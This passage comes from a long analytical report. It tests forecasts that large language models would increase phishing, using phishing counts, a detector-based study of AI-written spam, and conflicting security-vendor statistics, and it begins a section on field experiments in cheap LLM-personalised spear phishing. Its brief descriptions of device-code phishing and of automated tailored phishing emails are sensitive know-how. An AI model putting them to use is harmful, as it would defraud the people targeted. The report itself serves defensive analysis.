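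None of these series covers spam that is merely commercial. A flood of machine-written advertisements would leave all of them unchanged.

### Texts, calls and advertisements

While reported email campaigns declined, phishing by text message (smishing) and by phone (vishing) grew. In the last quarter of 2023 OpSec Security, another of APWG's data suppliers, recorded about three and a half times as many vishing incidents as a year earlier. By late 2025 Crane Authentication, also a supplier, recorded smishing growing by 30% to 40% every quarter, which would mean a threefold to fourfold increase in a year. In the second quarter of 2026, smishing rose 40% and vishing 20%.

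Criminals like text messages because they bypass email filters. Some also combine email with phone calls in hybrid vishing, where the victim receives an email about a charge for something they never bought, with a number to call for a refund. Fortra rarely saw hybrid vishing before 2023, but by the end of that year it made up 6% of the attacks the company recorded. The most common lure was a fake bill from Geek Squad, an American computer-repair service.

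The shift began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. In its press release on the last quarter of 2022, APWG reported that attacks on mobile subscribers were "nearly doubling" as vishing surged. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that quarter. AI may have helped later. In December 2025, APWG published a comment that phishing kits and AI helped gangs run campaigns more efficiently on any medium, but it did not quantify the effect.

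Better detection also explains some of the growth. Researchers found more scam texts in the third quarter of 2025 partly because they had improved their honeypot, a decoy that attracts scammers and records them, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025*. Not every new channel kept growing, either. Mimecast, an email-security company, found 9% fewer malicious QR codes in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before.

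The largest percentage increases come from social media. ZeroFox, the company behind the 2016 Twitter experiment, recorded a 571% rise in threats in advertisements on Meta's platforms between the first and second quarters of 2026. Over the same period, threats rose 294% on Reddit and 88% on Facebook. APWG warns that these are growth rates, not incident counts, so the 571% rise may have started from a very small base.

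ZeroFox's "threats" also include much more than phishing, which made up only 3.5% of its social media threats that quarter. Piracy made up about 20%, up from 1% in 2025. Such a large change within months suggests that ZeroFox's customers, or what it searches for on their behalf, may have changed too. These figures are good evidence that fraudsters use social media advertising, but poor evidence of how much total fraud has grown.

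The move between channels makes APWG's flat count harder to interpret. A text message that links to a fake bank page can still add to the count if somebody reports the link, but a phone call cannot because there is no site. Total attack volume may therefore have risen while the number of phishing sites stayed flat. However, the title of Schneier and Raghavan's essay predicted a flood of scam email, so this would be a different outcome.

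### How the forecasts did on volume

Europol warned about what criminals might do, so a lack of growth in phishing volume would not prove it wrong. It was right that ChatGPT could write convincing phishing text. But the counts available for the next two years do not show the increase in scale that interested its researchers.

The tidal wave of email scams did not appear in any of these counts in 2023 or 2024, so the title was wrong as a forecast of email volume for at least the first two years. APWG counted 597,789 attacks in April 2023, when the essay came out, but May and June averaged about 344,000. These counts don't test the essay's central claim, that LLMs would conduct the conversations, because a scammer's chatbot could be talking to thousands of people without adding any phishing sites.

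Two of the three phishing series fell after the NCSC forecast in 2024 that cyber attacks would increase. APWG counted 21% fewer phishing attacks in the last quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2023, just before the forecast. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell 36% between 2023 and 2025. Interisle's count rose sharply, but mostly in the second of the two years. None of the three series is specific to the UK, and the forecast also covered attacks that do not involve phishing, so it may have been right overall. The forecast's probability of 95% or more looks overconfident for phishing alone.

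The NCSC treated the forecast as fulfilled well before the deadline. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, which announced its chief's first major speech, stated in nearly the same words as the forecast that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, and referred back to the January 2024 assessment. That judgement may rest on intelligence that the public cannot see. But criminals could be using AI to try to launch more attacks without the number of attacks going up.

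If the NCSC meant only that there would be more attacks with AI than without it, the counts cannot show whether it was right, because attacks might have fallen further without AI.

### The rise in 2026

The NCSC's 2025 forecast runs to 2027, and several measures have risen since it came out. APWG recorded 425,808 attacks in June 2026, and the number of phishing email campaigns reported to it more than doubled that month, from 20,129 to 45,156. Because the two measures jumped together, a quirk in one of them is less likely to explain the rise, although a burst of reports from one source could raise both.

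It is too early to call this a surge. In April and May, APWG's count was almost exactly at the first quarter's monthly average, so the whole increase between the two quarters came in June. The first half of 2026 had slightly fewer attacks than the first half of 2025, whichever figure one uses for the doubtful second quarter of 2025.

Interisle counted 1,028,332 attacks from February to April 2026, slightly fewer than in the average quarter of the preceding year, so growth had levelled off by then. It says the number of reports then rose 43% over the next three months, to 2.2 million.

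Companies that investigate break-ins have seen a rise too. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, found that phishing was the way in for just over half of the incidents it handled in the spring and early summer of 2026, up from a third in the previous quarter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026). This is a share of incidents, so it would also rise if attackers used other methods less.

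The most direct link to automation is in device-code phishing, where the attacker starts a login on their own machine and tricks the victim into approving it by typing a code into the real company's login page. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reported that Huntress, a security company, observed 1,380% more of these attacks in the first four months of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. Axios attributed the increase partly to criminals automating whole attacks and not just the emails. The starting number is unstated, however, and a nearly fifteenfold rise in one type of phishing may add little to the total.

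APWG's figures for the rest of 2026 will show whether June was the start of a lasting increase. If every month from July to December matched June, the total for the year would be about 4.6 million attacks. That would be a fifth more than in 2025 but still fewer than in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month.

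## The Columbia–Barracuda study of AI-written spam

Counts of phishing sites and complaints do not show whether a person or an LLM wrote the messages. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this directly in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. Barracuda's estimate that AI wrote about half of all spam by April 2025 comes from their work. More precisely, they estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the BEC emails in their collection. The rise is so large that the prediction of a growing AI share is almost certainly correct for spam, though the exact percentages are less certain. The study did not measure how many emails attackers sent or how well the emails worked.

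### Finding AI text without labels

The paper's ten authors presented it at the ACM Internet Measurement Conference, an academic meeting. They analysed hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. (Asaf Cidon, the Columbia professor who advised Hao, spoke of "millions" of emails in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026), but the paper gives the smaller figure.)

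CybersecAsia reported that the researchers acknowledged they could see only the content of an attack, not the method behind it. They therefore needed two sets of emails whose origin they knew.

To calibrate three detectors, the researchers ran each one on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which they treated as human-written, and on a varied collection of emails they had LLMs write. The share of human emails that a detector flagged as AI-written was its false positive rate, and the share of LLM emails it flagged was its true positive rate. They then ran all three detectors on the real emails.

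The human set may have included some AI-written emails, because OpenAI had already found spammers using its models by March 2022. A few such emails would make a detector's false alarm rate look higher than it was, and correcting for the inflated rate would make the study underestimate the AI share.

### From flagged emails to an AI share

If both error rates are known, a standard formula turns the share of emails that a detector flags into an estimate of the AI share:

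true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that LLMs wrote 600 of 1,000 spam emails, and that a detector recognises 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. It flags 432 of the AI emails and 8 of the 400 human ones, or 44% of the total. A researcher who knows only that percentage and the detector's two rates can calculate the true AI-written share as (0.44 − 0.02) / (0.72 − 0.02) = 0.60.

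The true positive rate is the less reliable of the two rates, because criminals may use different models from the researchers, give them different instructions or edit the results by hand. In the example, a researcher who assumed that the detector recognised 90% of AI text would estimate the AI share at 48%, while assuming 60% would raise the estimate to 72%.

Hao and colleagues reported a minimum AI share, based on the most precise of their three detectors, the one whose flags are most likely to be right. A minimum can be calculated without knowing the true positive rate, by assuming that the detector recognises every AI email, which gives the lowest result. In the example, the AI share would still be 43% under that assumption.

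Treating the estimates as minimums assumes that the false positive rate stayed the same after 2022, and it may not have. Human spammers could, for example, have started using grammar software or copying phrases from AI-written websites. The table is an illustration, not a result from the paper. It shows how much a change in the rate would matter if 51% and 14% were the raw shares flagged by a detector that recognised all AI text.

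| False positive rate in 2025 | Minimum AI share of spam | Minimum AI share of BEC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51% | 14% |
| 5% | 48% | 9% |
| 10% | 46% | 4% |
| 14% | 43% | 0% |

An unnoticed rise in false alarms would therefore hardly change the spam finding but could account for most of the BEC finding. False alarms could explain the entire spam finding only if the detector flagged about half of all human-written spam as AI-written.

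All three detectors showed a steady increase in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam, so the trend is less likely to come from a quirk in one detector. But the three results are not fully independent, because the researchers calibrated all the detectors on the same old emails, and a change in how people write spam could skew all three at once.

### What changed after ChatGPT

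Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that AI-written spam began to increase soon after ChatGPT's release and kept increasing until at least early 2024. Barracuda reported that in the year to April 2025, attackers used AI much more often in spam than in other kinds of attack. If the AI share started near zero in November 2022, it grew by an average of almost two percentage points a month in spam and half a point in BEC, where writing the email is a smaller part of the work.

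Neither headline figure measures ordinary phishing, so 51% is not the share of phishing written by AI.

Barracuda found that the AI-written emails were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than the human-written ones. Some of this difference may come from the detectors, which classify text by its style and so probably catch polished AI emails more often than casual or clumsy ones. The AI emails they miss count as human-written, which makes AI writing look more uniformly polished than it is. In *SoK*, a review of 56 studies of LLM-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) noted that such emails can contain fewer obvious errors while keeping small imperfections that make them seem authentic.

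The AI-written emails were about as urgent in tone as the human-written ones. Barracuda concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to refine their emails, and possibly their English, without changing their tactics. According to Chen and colleagues, however, LLM-written phishing in experiments often combines a wider range of persuasion techniques than human phishing, which relies more on appeals to authority and scarcity.

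Both results could be right if real spammers mostly ask an LLM to improve an existing email, while researchers ask it to write a new one. But urgency is only one way to pressure a reader, and spam may have changed in ways that a measure of urgency would miss.

The researchers also found signs that spammers used LLMs to produce many versions of one email. Barracuda published two examples that appear to be the same message with different wording. Varied wording helps spammers because filters can recognise a mass mailing by its repeated text.

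Barracuda suggested that attackers were testing which wording worked best, as marketers do when they send two versions of an advertisement and keep the one that gets more responses. The reworded emails are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it, because we can't tell from the text of an email whether the spammers recorded the responses to each version and dropped the less successful ones. Hao told Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, that attackers were primarily using AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors, which is a simpler explanation.

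### What one company's caught mail can show

The study used emails that Barracuda had detected, although the title of Barracuda's post refers to spam "in your inbox". The body of the post refers more accurately to the junk folder. AI's share of spam could differ greatly between the two. Suppose attackers send 1,000 spam emails, half of them AI-written, and a filter misses 5% of the human-written ones and 10% of the AI-written ones. AI then wrote 49% of the emails that the filter catches, but 67% of the 75 that reach the inbox. If AI text helps spam get past filters, as Hao believed, a study of caught mail will understate AI's share of the spam that people see. It would overstate that share if Barracuda's filters were better at catching AI text.

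Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Spammers who write in their own language have less need for an LLM to correct their writing. But gangs that previously could not write good Japanese or Finnish may now depend on LLMs to reach people in Japan or Finland. The AI share of spam in other languages could therefore be lower or higher than 51%.

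The figure is also a share of emails, not of spammers, so one large sender who starts using an LLM could raise it by several percentage points even if hundreds of smaller senders change nothing.

Some of the emails classified as AI-generated may have been written by a spammer who asked an LLM only to correct the text or produce twenty variations. Detectors analyze only the finished text, so they cannot reliably separate these emails from ones that an LLM wrote from scratch. The 51% figure is a reasonable estimate of the AI-generated share if "generated" includes rewording, but it does not mean that AI came up with half of the scams.

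Barracuda has a commercial interest in the subject, and its post recommends a product with AI-based detection. But the study does not seem designed to produce the most alarming number. The researchers reported a minimum, gave the much lower figure for BEC alongside the one for spam, and submitted the work to an academic conference. Cidon told Shein that AI-written spam was nothing to worry about as long as it was only text.

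The study's main limitation for judging the forecasts is that AI's share of spam does not show whether the volume of spam rose. APWG's quarterly count of phishing attacks fell by about a quarter while LLMs went from writing almost none of the spam to writing half of it. The two series are not directly comparable because spam and phishing are different, but they do not support the idea that attackers who start using LLMs will necessarily launch more attacks.

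The study also didn't track what recipients did, so it couldn't show whether cleaner writing made the emails more convincing. Chen and colleagues found the same gap in much of the research they reviewed. Most studies judged whether an LLM's output looked like plausible phishing, and fewer measured whether anybody clicked, gave away information or paid. The reviewers warned against treating fluent text as evidence of effective phishing.

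### Spam compared with ordinary email

Legitimate writers started using LLMs in the same period, so some increase in AI-written spam would have been likely even if the technology had no special appeal to criminals. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024, later updated) offers a rough comparison. Mimecast sampled 2,000 emails a month, both harmless and malicious, from January 2022 to March 2025 and found that AI wrote up to 10% of a month's sample.

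If both estimates are about right, AI-written messages were at least five times as common in spam as in email generally. The gap between spam and legitimate email may be even wider, because Mimecast's sample included some malicious messages. Spammers have good reasons to adopt LLMs faster than other people. They need many versions of the same text, often in a foreign language, and they have less to lose if a few contain mistakes.

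However, the two companies have different customers and used different detectors. Mimecast trained its detector on more than 70,000 emails from its own data and 17,000 it generated with models from five companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did not publish a false positive rate with its result. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written emails, false alarms would account for nearly half of the 10%.

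Mimecast's detector could also have missed a lot of AI text. The company built it using a mixture of current and historical emails, so some of the emails it treated as human-written may have come from an LLM. The detector would then learn to classify similar emails as human-written. Hao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using only emails from before ChatGPT as their human baseline.

Scientific writing also changed. Mimecast cites an analysis of 14 million papers in which the word "delves" appeared 25 times more often in 2024 than before. Word counts like this can reveal a change across many papers without anyone having to decide whether an LLM wrote a particular one. But they don't directly measure the share of papers that used AI, because one paper may use a typical AI word several times and another not at all.

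AI text is a poor reason to block an email because honest people also write with LLMs. Suppose a mailbox receives 900 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, and LLMs wrote 10% of the legitimate emails and 51% of the spam. A filter that blocked all AI text would stop 90 legitimate emails and 51 spam emails, and would let through the 49 spam emails that people wrote.

Mimecast advises analysts to look for typical AI phrases, such as "delve deeper into this", especially from people who don't normally write that way. This may help in combination with other clues, but some of the signs are very weak. For one of its examples of an AI-written BEC email, the only indicator Mimecast lists is the greeting "Hello!". Chen and colleagues note that the features researchers associate with LLM-written phishing also appear in harmless messages and do not directly reveal intent to deceive.

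### The figure after publication

Press coverage often dropped the study's qualifications. The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* claimed that AI "now generates almost all of your junk mail", although the article itself referred to a majority. OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, extended a result about mail caught by one company to spam worldwide. It also applied the figure to malicious emails in general, although the study had found a much lower share in BEC.

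Even Barracuda (2026) got the dates wrong. Its summary of a Forbes article applied the 51% to all spam detected between February 2022 and April 2025, but the paper gives 51% as the level reached by the end of that period. If the AI share rose in a straight line from zero in November 2022 and the amount of spam stayed constant, the average for the whole period would be about 20%.

Cidon gave no newer measurement in the February 2026 interview with Columbia Magazine. The study had found no evidence of entirely new forms of trickery, but Cidon suspected that scammers might since have begun using them, and worried most about fake video and cloned voices. Reports of such attacks were still mostly anecdotal. Cidon said reliable, current statistics on cybercrime trends were not publicly available because large technology companies and their customers hold most of the data. Security companies' published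 estimates of the AI share range from under 5% to over 80%.

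## Security companies' figures, from under 5% to over 80%

*Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) covers phishing emails reported by users of Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to spot phishing. In each of the first 11 months of 2025, under 5% of these emails showed signs of AI. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) puts the share at 82.6% for September 2024 to February 2025. Both could be correct, because the two companies counted different emails and probably different signs of AI. Two widely quoted figures from 2023 seemed to show that the surge had arrived, but they did not measure AI use.

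### The 1,265% rise

On 30 October 2023 SlashNext (2023), which sells filters for email, text messages and web browsers, announced that malicious phishing emails had increased almost 14-fold (by 1,265%) since the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

SlashNext compared the phishing it detected at the start and end of the period, but it published neither number, only an average of 31,000 attacks a day. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many emails it checked. A company that protects twice as many mailboxes will find about twice as much phishing, even if attackers send no more to each one. SlashNext did mention that more customers were looking for protection on mobile phones and other channels, but nothing suggests that its business grew 14-fold. Better detection would also raise the count.

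SlashNext's published numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other. An average of 31,000 attacks a day comes to about 11 million a year, yet the company said its analysis covered "billions of threats" that year.

SlashNext's chief executive, Patrick Harr, argued that such a large rise around ChatGPT's launch was "not a coincidence", but the company did not try to work out which emails an LLM had written. Harr added that the company's research showed criminals using ChatGPT to write phishing emails, and that the company did not want to exaggerate the threat. But evidence that some criminals used ChatGPT does not show how much of the rise it caused.

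Other counts for roughly the same period show far less growth. APWG's count of phishing sites fell 26% between the last quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. The security company Zscaler reported that attacks rose 58.2% in 2023, according to The Stack. A chart in McKinsey's *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity’s new hook* shows a 138% rise in phishing sites in 2023, from about two million to nearly five million. APWG also counted nearly five million for 2023, but it had counted 4.7 million for 2022, so McKinsey's larger increase comes from its much lower 2022 figure.

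SlashNext's figure had grown by May 2024, when SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the company's new finding that malicious emails had increased more than 41-fold since ChatGPT's release. BetaNews' *Malicious emails increase over 300 percent* reported that BEC rose only 29%, although it is unclear whether this covered six months or the whole period since the release. In either case, BEC grew far more slowly than the total. This fits poorly with SlashNext's explanation, because BEC depends heavily on persuasive text and Harr had singled it out as something criminals used ChatGPT to write.

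News coverage soon misreported the 1,265% figure. The headline of Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023) said ChatGPT "led to" the jump, which presented a coincidence in time as a cause. BetaNews' *Phishing emails increase over 1,200 percent since ChatGPT launch* attributed the figure to a survey of more than 300 security professionals. SlashNext had conducted such a survey, but the figure came from the company's detection data.

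Similar numbers then appeared in public debate without a clear source. In June 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the consultancy Accenture had seen a 1,000% increase in phishing over 12 months, but gave no source. A year later, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025) that cyber attacks had increased "by about a factor of 12, 1,200%" between 2023 and 2024. He thought this was probably because LLMs made phishing much easier.

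The size of Hinton's increase and his explanation for it both resemble SlashNext's, but he named no source, so the link is unconfirmed. SlashNext's 1,265% also covers an earlier period and only phishing. If Hinton's number did come from SlashNext, a figure for one company's phishing detections had become a claim about cyber attacks in general.

### Darktrace's "novel social engineering"

Darktrace sells AI software that learns how each employee normally uses email. In April 2023, it reported a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" across thousands of customers between January and February 2023 (Heinemeyer, 2023, *Cyber Security Threats*). It counted an attack as novel if the language differed strongly from that of other phishing emails.

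This definition does not identify AI writing, because it counts unusual scams written by hand and leaves out typical ones written by an LLM. The figure also compares just two months, and Heinemeyer's argument for a link to ChatGPT was again that the rise coincided with its widespread adoption.

The post also reports a less quoted finding, that the total number of email attacks on Darktrace's customers had stayed steady since ChatGPT's release. Attacks that relied on malicious links had declined, but IBTimes UK's report of a significant drop in malicious emails as a whole seems too broad. If the total was steady, the 135% rise reflects a change in the mix of attacks. For example, if 2% of attacks were novel in January, 4.7% would have been novel in February. That is a large relative increase, but more than 95% of attacks would still have been of familiar kinds.

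Three days later, KnowBe4's blog published *Social Engineering Attacks Utilizing Generative AI Increase by 135%* (Sjouwerman, 2023), a title that dropped the word "novel" and presented AI use as established. When Darktrace reported a further 35% rise between September and December 2023, Techzine noted that the link to LLMs was still unconfirmed.

### Hoxhunt's jump from 4% to 56%

Unlike SlashNext and Darktrace, Hoxhunt looked for AI use in the emails themselves. Its analysts sampled the phishing emails that its four million users had reported, nearly all of which had got past a filter. They found signs of AI in 4% of the November 2025 sample, 56% of December's and 40% of January 2026's.

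The signs included:

- descriptive comments in the email's hidden code, such as "Main Content" or "Click to Call"
- emojis next to the action the victim should take, such as a telephone beside a number
- highlighted boxes with a thick left border, and buttons with rounded corners
- polished grammar and formal language

LLMs often produce these features, but so do professional web designers, and a criminal may copy a template from a real company, so the analysts described the emails as "possibly" made with AI. They would also have missed any LLM-written email that had none of these features. Hoxhunt published no error rates or sample sizes, though it said November's sample was smaller than the other two.

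A 14-fold increase in the AI-assisted share in one month is too sudden to look like thousands of criminals gradually adopting a new tool. If the number of other phishing emails had stayed the same, AI-assisted emails would have had to increase about 30-fold, and the total would have more than doubled. If the total had stayed the same, AI-assisted emails would have replaced more than half of the others. Hoxhunt did not publish totals for those months. APWG's count fell 4% in the last quarter of 2025, which fits replacement better than a large rise in volume, but APWG's figure counts phishing sites over a whole quarter, not emails in a single month.

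A few large campaigns, or one popular phishing kit, could explain the jump. The emails appeared to come from many different organisations but shared the same kinds of boxes, buttons and hidden comments, which suggests a common source for at least some of them. But the lures varied, and the four most common themes (free offers, banks and other financial services, invoices, and HR notices) made up only 48% of the AI-assisted emails. A single kit can produce many lures, however, and Hoxhunt counted emails, not campaigns, so its figures cannot show whether the jump came from a few sources or many.

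Baker and Cartier wrote that the trend had "held steady into 2026", but the share fell by 16 percentage points in January, and they gave no figures for later months. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the findings, also stops at January. December may have been the start of a lasting change or partly a holiday peak, since many of the lures suited the end of the year.

Hoxhunt's analysts described the emails as more polished versions of familiar scams, and did not find the mass personalisation that many forecasters expected. Criminals tried to insert personal details automatically, but this often failed and left placeholders such as "##victimdomain##" in the text. These errors did not decline during 2025.

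### KnowBe4's 83% and Kaseya's

KnowBe4 (2025) announced that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed "exhibited some use of AI". The emails came from KnowBe4 Defend, the company's email-security product. KnowBe4 doesn't explain in either the announcement or the report how it recognised AI use, and "some use" could cover anything from writing the whole email to making a logo.

KnowBe4 may have treated small variations between emails as a sign of AI, which would make its figure far too high. In 2024 it found AI use in 73.8% of all phishing emails but in 90.9% of what it calls polymorphic phishing, a series of nearly identical emails that differ in small details to get past filters. Its examples of polymorphic subject lines end in random strings such as "#az0vw#k8dpj", which a simple program can generate without an LLM.

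The report's numbers make this hard to check. It says 76.4% of phishing attacks in 2024 were polymorphic, but the highest monthly figure in its chart is 74.3%, and KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) gives 56.9% for the same year. KnowBe4 found AI in about 18% of the emails that were not polymorphic if 76.4% is right, and in about half of them if 56.9% is right.

Egress, which first built Defend, had doubted that anyone could make such a measurement. Its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (October 2023), which used data from the same product, found that no person or tool could definitively tell whether a chatbot had written an attack, according to Help Net Security's *LLMs lower the barrier for entry into cybercrime*. Many AI text detectors needed at least 250 characters, and 44.9% of phishing emails were shorter. Another 26.5% had fewer than 500 characters, so detectors were unreliable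 or useless for 71.4% of attacks.

KnowBe4 may have solved this problem since. The average phishing email in its 2025 report was 1,058 characters long, and detectors may have improved. But Jack Chapman, who worked at Egress in 2023 and introduced KnowBe4's 2025 and 2026 reports, does not explain in them what changed.

The 2026 report raised the figure to 85.8% and called these attacks "AI driven", a much stronger claim than "some use of AI". It again gave no method. The landing page for the next edition, KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing Threat Trends Report, Vol. 8* (2026), leads with a 29.8% rise in phishing and gives no figure for the share of attacks that used AI.

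In March 2026 Kaseya (2026), which sells IT management and security software, announced that AI-generated phishing had become "the baseline" in 2025. Its report included a figure of 83%, which ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) attributes to "industry research" that Kaseya had cited, without naming the source. The figure is probably KnowBe4's 82.6% rounded up, not independent support for it, because both refer to phishing emails that use AI in some way. If so, the data ended in February 2025 and don't cover most of the year Kaseya was describing.

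Later accounts did not make clear that Kaseya's figure was second-hand. Teiss' *Hackers using AI to generate phishing emails at scale, says Kaseya* reported "more than 83%", although the figure was 82.6%. ITPro's *Email Security at an Inflection Point* (2026), a promotional page, said that Kaseya's report "reveals" the figure. Kaseya advertises the report as drawing on billions of analysed emails, so readers could assume that the company had measured the 83% itself.

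Kaseya also repeated click rates of 54% for AI-generated phishing and 12% for other phishing, which WatchGuard's *AI-Generated Phishing Achieves a 54% Click Rate* traces to Microsoft. ITPro's article puts annual phishing losses at $70 billion, more than four times the $16.6 billion that its promotional page gives for all cybercrime in 2024. The $70 billion is probably an error for $70 million.

### Verizon's doubling

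Verizon's *Stack your cybersecurity knowledge—and watch attacks topple* (2025), a summary of the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, reports that AI-generated text in malicious emails doubled over two years. One of Verizon's partners made the measurement, according to PhoneArena's *Ransomware, espionage and data breaches?* (2025). CIO Dive reported that the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable over the same period. Chris Novak, who heads Verizon's security business, told CIO Dive that AI's effect on breaches "remains limited".

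This evidence is useful because it compares AI use with a result that matters to victims. But its strength depends on the starting share of AI-written emails, which neither the summary nor the coverage gives. If AI-written emails succeed twice as often as others, an increase in their share from 5% to 10% would raise the overall success rate by only about 5%, which would be easy to miss in breach statistics. An increase from 40% to 80% would raise it by about 29%, and a stable breach rate would be much harder to explain. Better defenses could also have offset an improvement in the emails.

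The table below sets out what each company measured.

| Company | What it counted | Compared with | How it judged AI use | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlashNext | Phishing emails it detected up to autumn 2023 | Those in the last quarter of 2022 | It did not; it cited the timing | Email, web and mobile filters |
| Heinemeyer, for Darktrace | Phishing emails with unusual language in February 2023 | Those in January 2023 | It did not; it cited the timing | AI-based email security |
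| Baker and Cartier, for Hoxhunt | Emails with signs of AI | A sample of reported phishing emails | Traces in text, design and code | Phishing training |
| KnowBe4 | Emails with "some use of AI" | All phishing emails it analysed | Unpublished | Training and email security |
| Kaseya | Phishing emails using AI content | Unstated | It cited other research | IT and security software |
| Verizon | AI text in malicious emails | The level two years earlier | A partner's analysis | Telecoms and security services |

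### How correct figures can disagree

Differences in what companies count can produce almost the whole range of estimates, even if no company makes a mistake. Suppose attackers send 1,000 phishing emails in a month, in ten campaigns. An LLM wrote all 500 emails in the largest campaign. People wrote the other 500, but used AI for something else in 330 of them, such as a logo or the code of a fake login page. A filter lets through 10 of the LLM-written emails and 200 of the human-written ones.

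| Measure | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with any use of AI | 830 of 1,000 | 83% |
| Caught emails with AI-written text | 490 of 790 | 62% |
| All emails with AI-written text | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Campaigns with AI-written text | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Delivered emails with AI-written text | 10 of 210 | 5% |

Suppose that the next month, the gang behind the largest campaign finds a way past the filter, and 250 of its emails get through. AI-written emails then make up 250 of the 450 delivered, or 56%. Attackers' use of AI hasn't changed, but a company that studies delivered mail would see the AI-written share rise elevenfold.

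Something like this may have happened to Hoxhunt in December. Baker and Cartier believed that filters had been stopping large numbers of AI-written phishing emails for years before many reached inboxes. That could also help explain why Hoxhunt found so little AI-written phishing in early 2025, while the Columbia–Barracuda study estimated that AI wrote half of the spam Barracuda caught at that time, although spam and phishing are different. Hoxhunt's figures also miss any AI-written email so convincing that nobody reported it.

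### One number, retold

Within weeks, some coverage misreported Hoxhunt's jump from 4% to 56%. Baker and Cartier had described a change between two monthly samples of reported phishing emails, some of which might not have involved AI. SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026) kept most of the detail, including the signs of AI and the failed personalisation. Sivesind's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* (2026) applied the 56% to all threats that got past filters and called the attacks "highly personalized", which contradicts Hoxhunt's description.

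Ten days after Sivesind's article, *AI-Generated Phishing Emails* (Leo, 2026), a post for the scam-checking service ScamVerify, presented the same two percentages as a rise over three years, from 4% in 2023 to 56% in 2026. Leo credited both figures to SlashNext and gave a plausible cause for the rise, criminals' growing use of free language models since 2023. But the figures came from a different company and described a jump within a month.

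Smaller reporting errors can be just as misleading. Egress found that detectors could not reliably judge 71.4% of phishing emails, but BetaNews' *Most AI detectors can't tell if a phishing email was written by* reported that nearly three-quarters of detectors could not tell, applying the figure to the tools instead of the emails. Verizon reported that AI text had doubled over two years. CIO Dive gave the period as one year, and TelecomTV's *Verizon report reveals ‘dramatic surge’ in data breaches* said the number of incidents had doubled, which confuses how criminals write with how often they attack.

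Some company figures also reach official-looking databases. In July 2026, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Driven Fraud and Phishing Attacks Surge Globally* (2026), recorded a 94% increase in phishing found by Infobip, a messaging company. The entry's AI-generated summary is about "AI-powered online fraud" but does not explain how anyone established that AI was behind the increase. The OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views, but readers who see only the number and the OECD's name may give the figure more weight than they would a company's press release.

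### The companies' case

Security companies can reasonably argue that nobody else has the data. They see millions of private emails, including ones that no victim reports, while police forces see mainly complaints and APWG relies partly on forwarded emails. Customers would object if a company published their emails so that outsiders could check its results. Companies can also report quickly. Hoxhunt published its December and January figures by March.

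Security companies do not always choose the most alarming number. For most of 2025, Hoxhunt reported that AI phishing was rare, and its chief executive, Mika Aalto, told Sivesind that much of the industry's "alarmist messaging" about AI itself resembled social engineering.

Even so, the companies tend to draw conclusions that favour their own products. Heinemeyer argued that training employees to recognise phishing was rapidly losing its value and that AI software should take over the task. Baker and Cartier, whose company sells training, reported that training cut malicious clicks by 87%. Both claims could be true, but the companies' commercial interest is a reason to ask for the evidence behind them.

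The companies could publish much of that evidence without exposing any customer's mail. SlashNext could have published the number of mailboxes it protected at the start and end of the year, and Hoxhunt could have published the size of its samples and the number of campaigns in them. KnowBe4 could run its test on phishing emails from before ChatGPT, as the Columbia–Barracuda researchers did with their detectors, to measure how often the test finds AI in emails that almost certainly involved none.

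## Field experiments on cheap personalised phishing

Counts of real phishing emails can show at most how many involve AI, so researchers who want to know whether AI makes phishing more effective have to send the emails themselves. They have done so several times since 2023, partly to test a forecast that LLMs would make spear phishing about as cheap as bulk phishing. The experiments confirm that software can research a stranger and write them a personal email for three or four cents, and that such emails draw more clicks than generic ones. The size of the difference is much less certain. The most widely quoted comparison, click rates of 54% against 12%, probably comes from two groups of 26 people.

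### The forecast

The 2018 argument was that cheap automation would make many more people worth a tailored attack. Hazell (2023) applied it to newer models in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*. He used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalised emails to more than 600 British members of parliament, based on their Wikipedia pages, for a fraction of a cent each. He calculated that Claude could write 1,000 such emails for $10 in under two hours.

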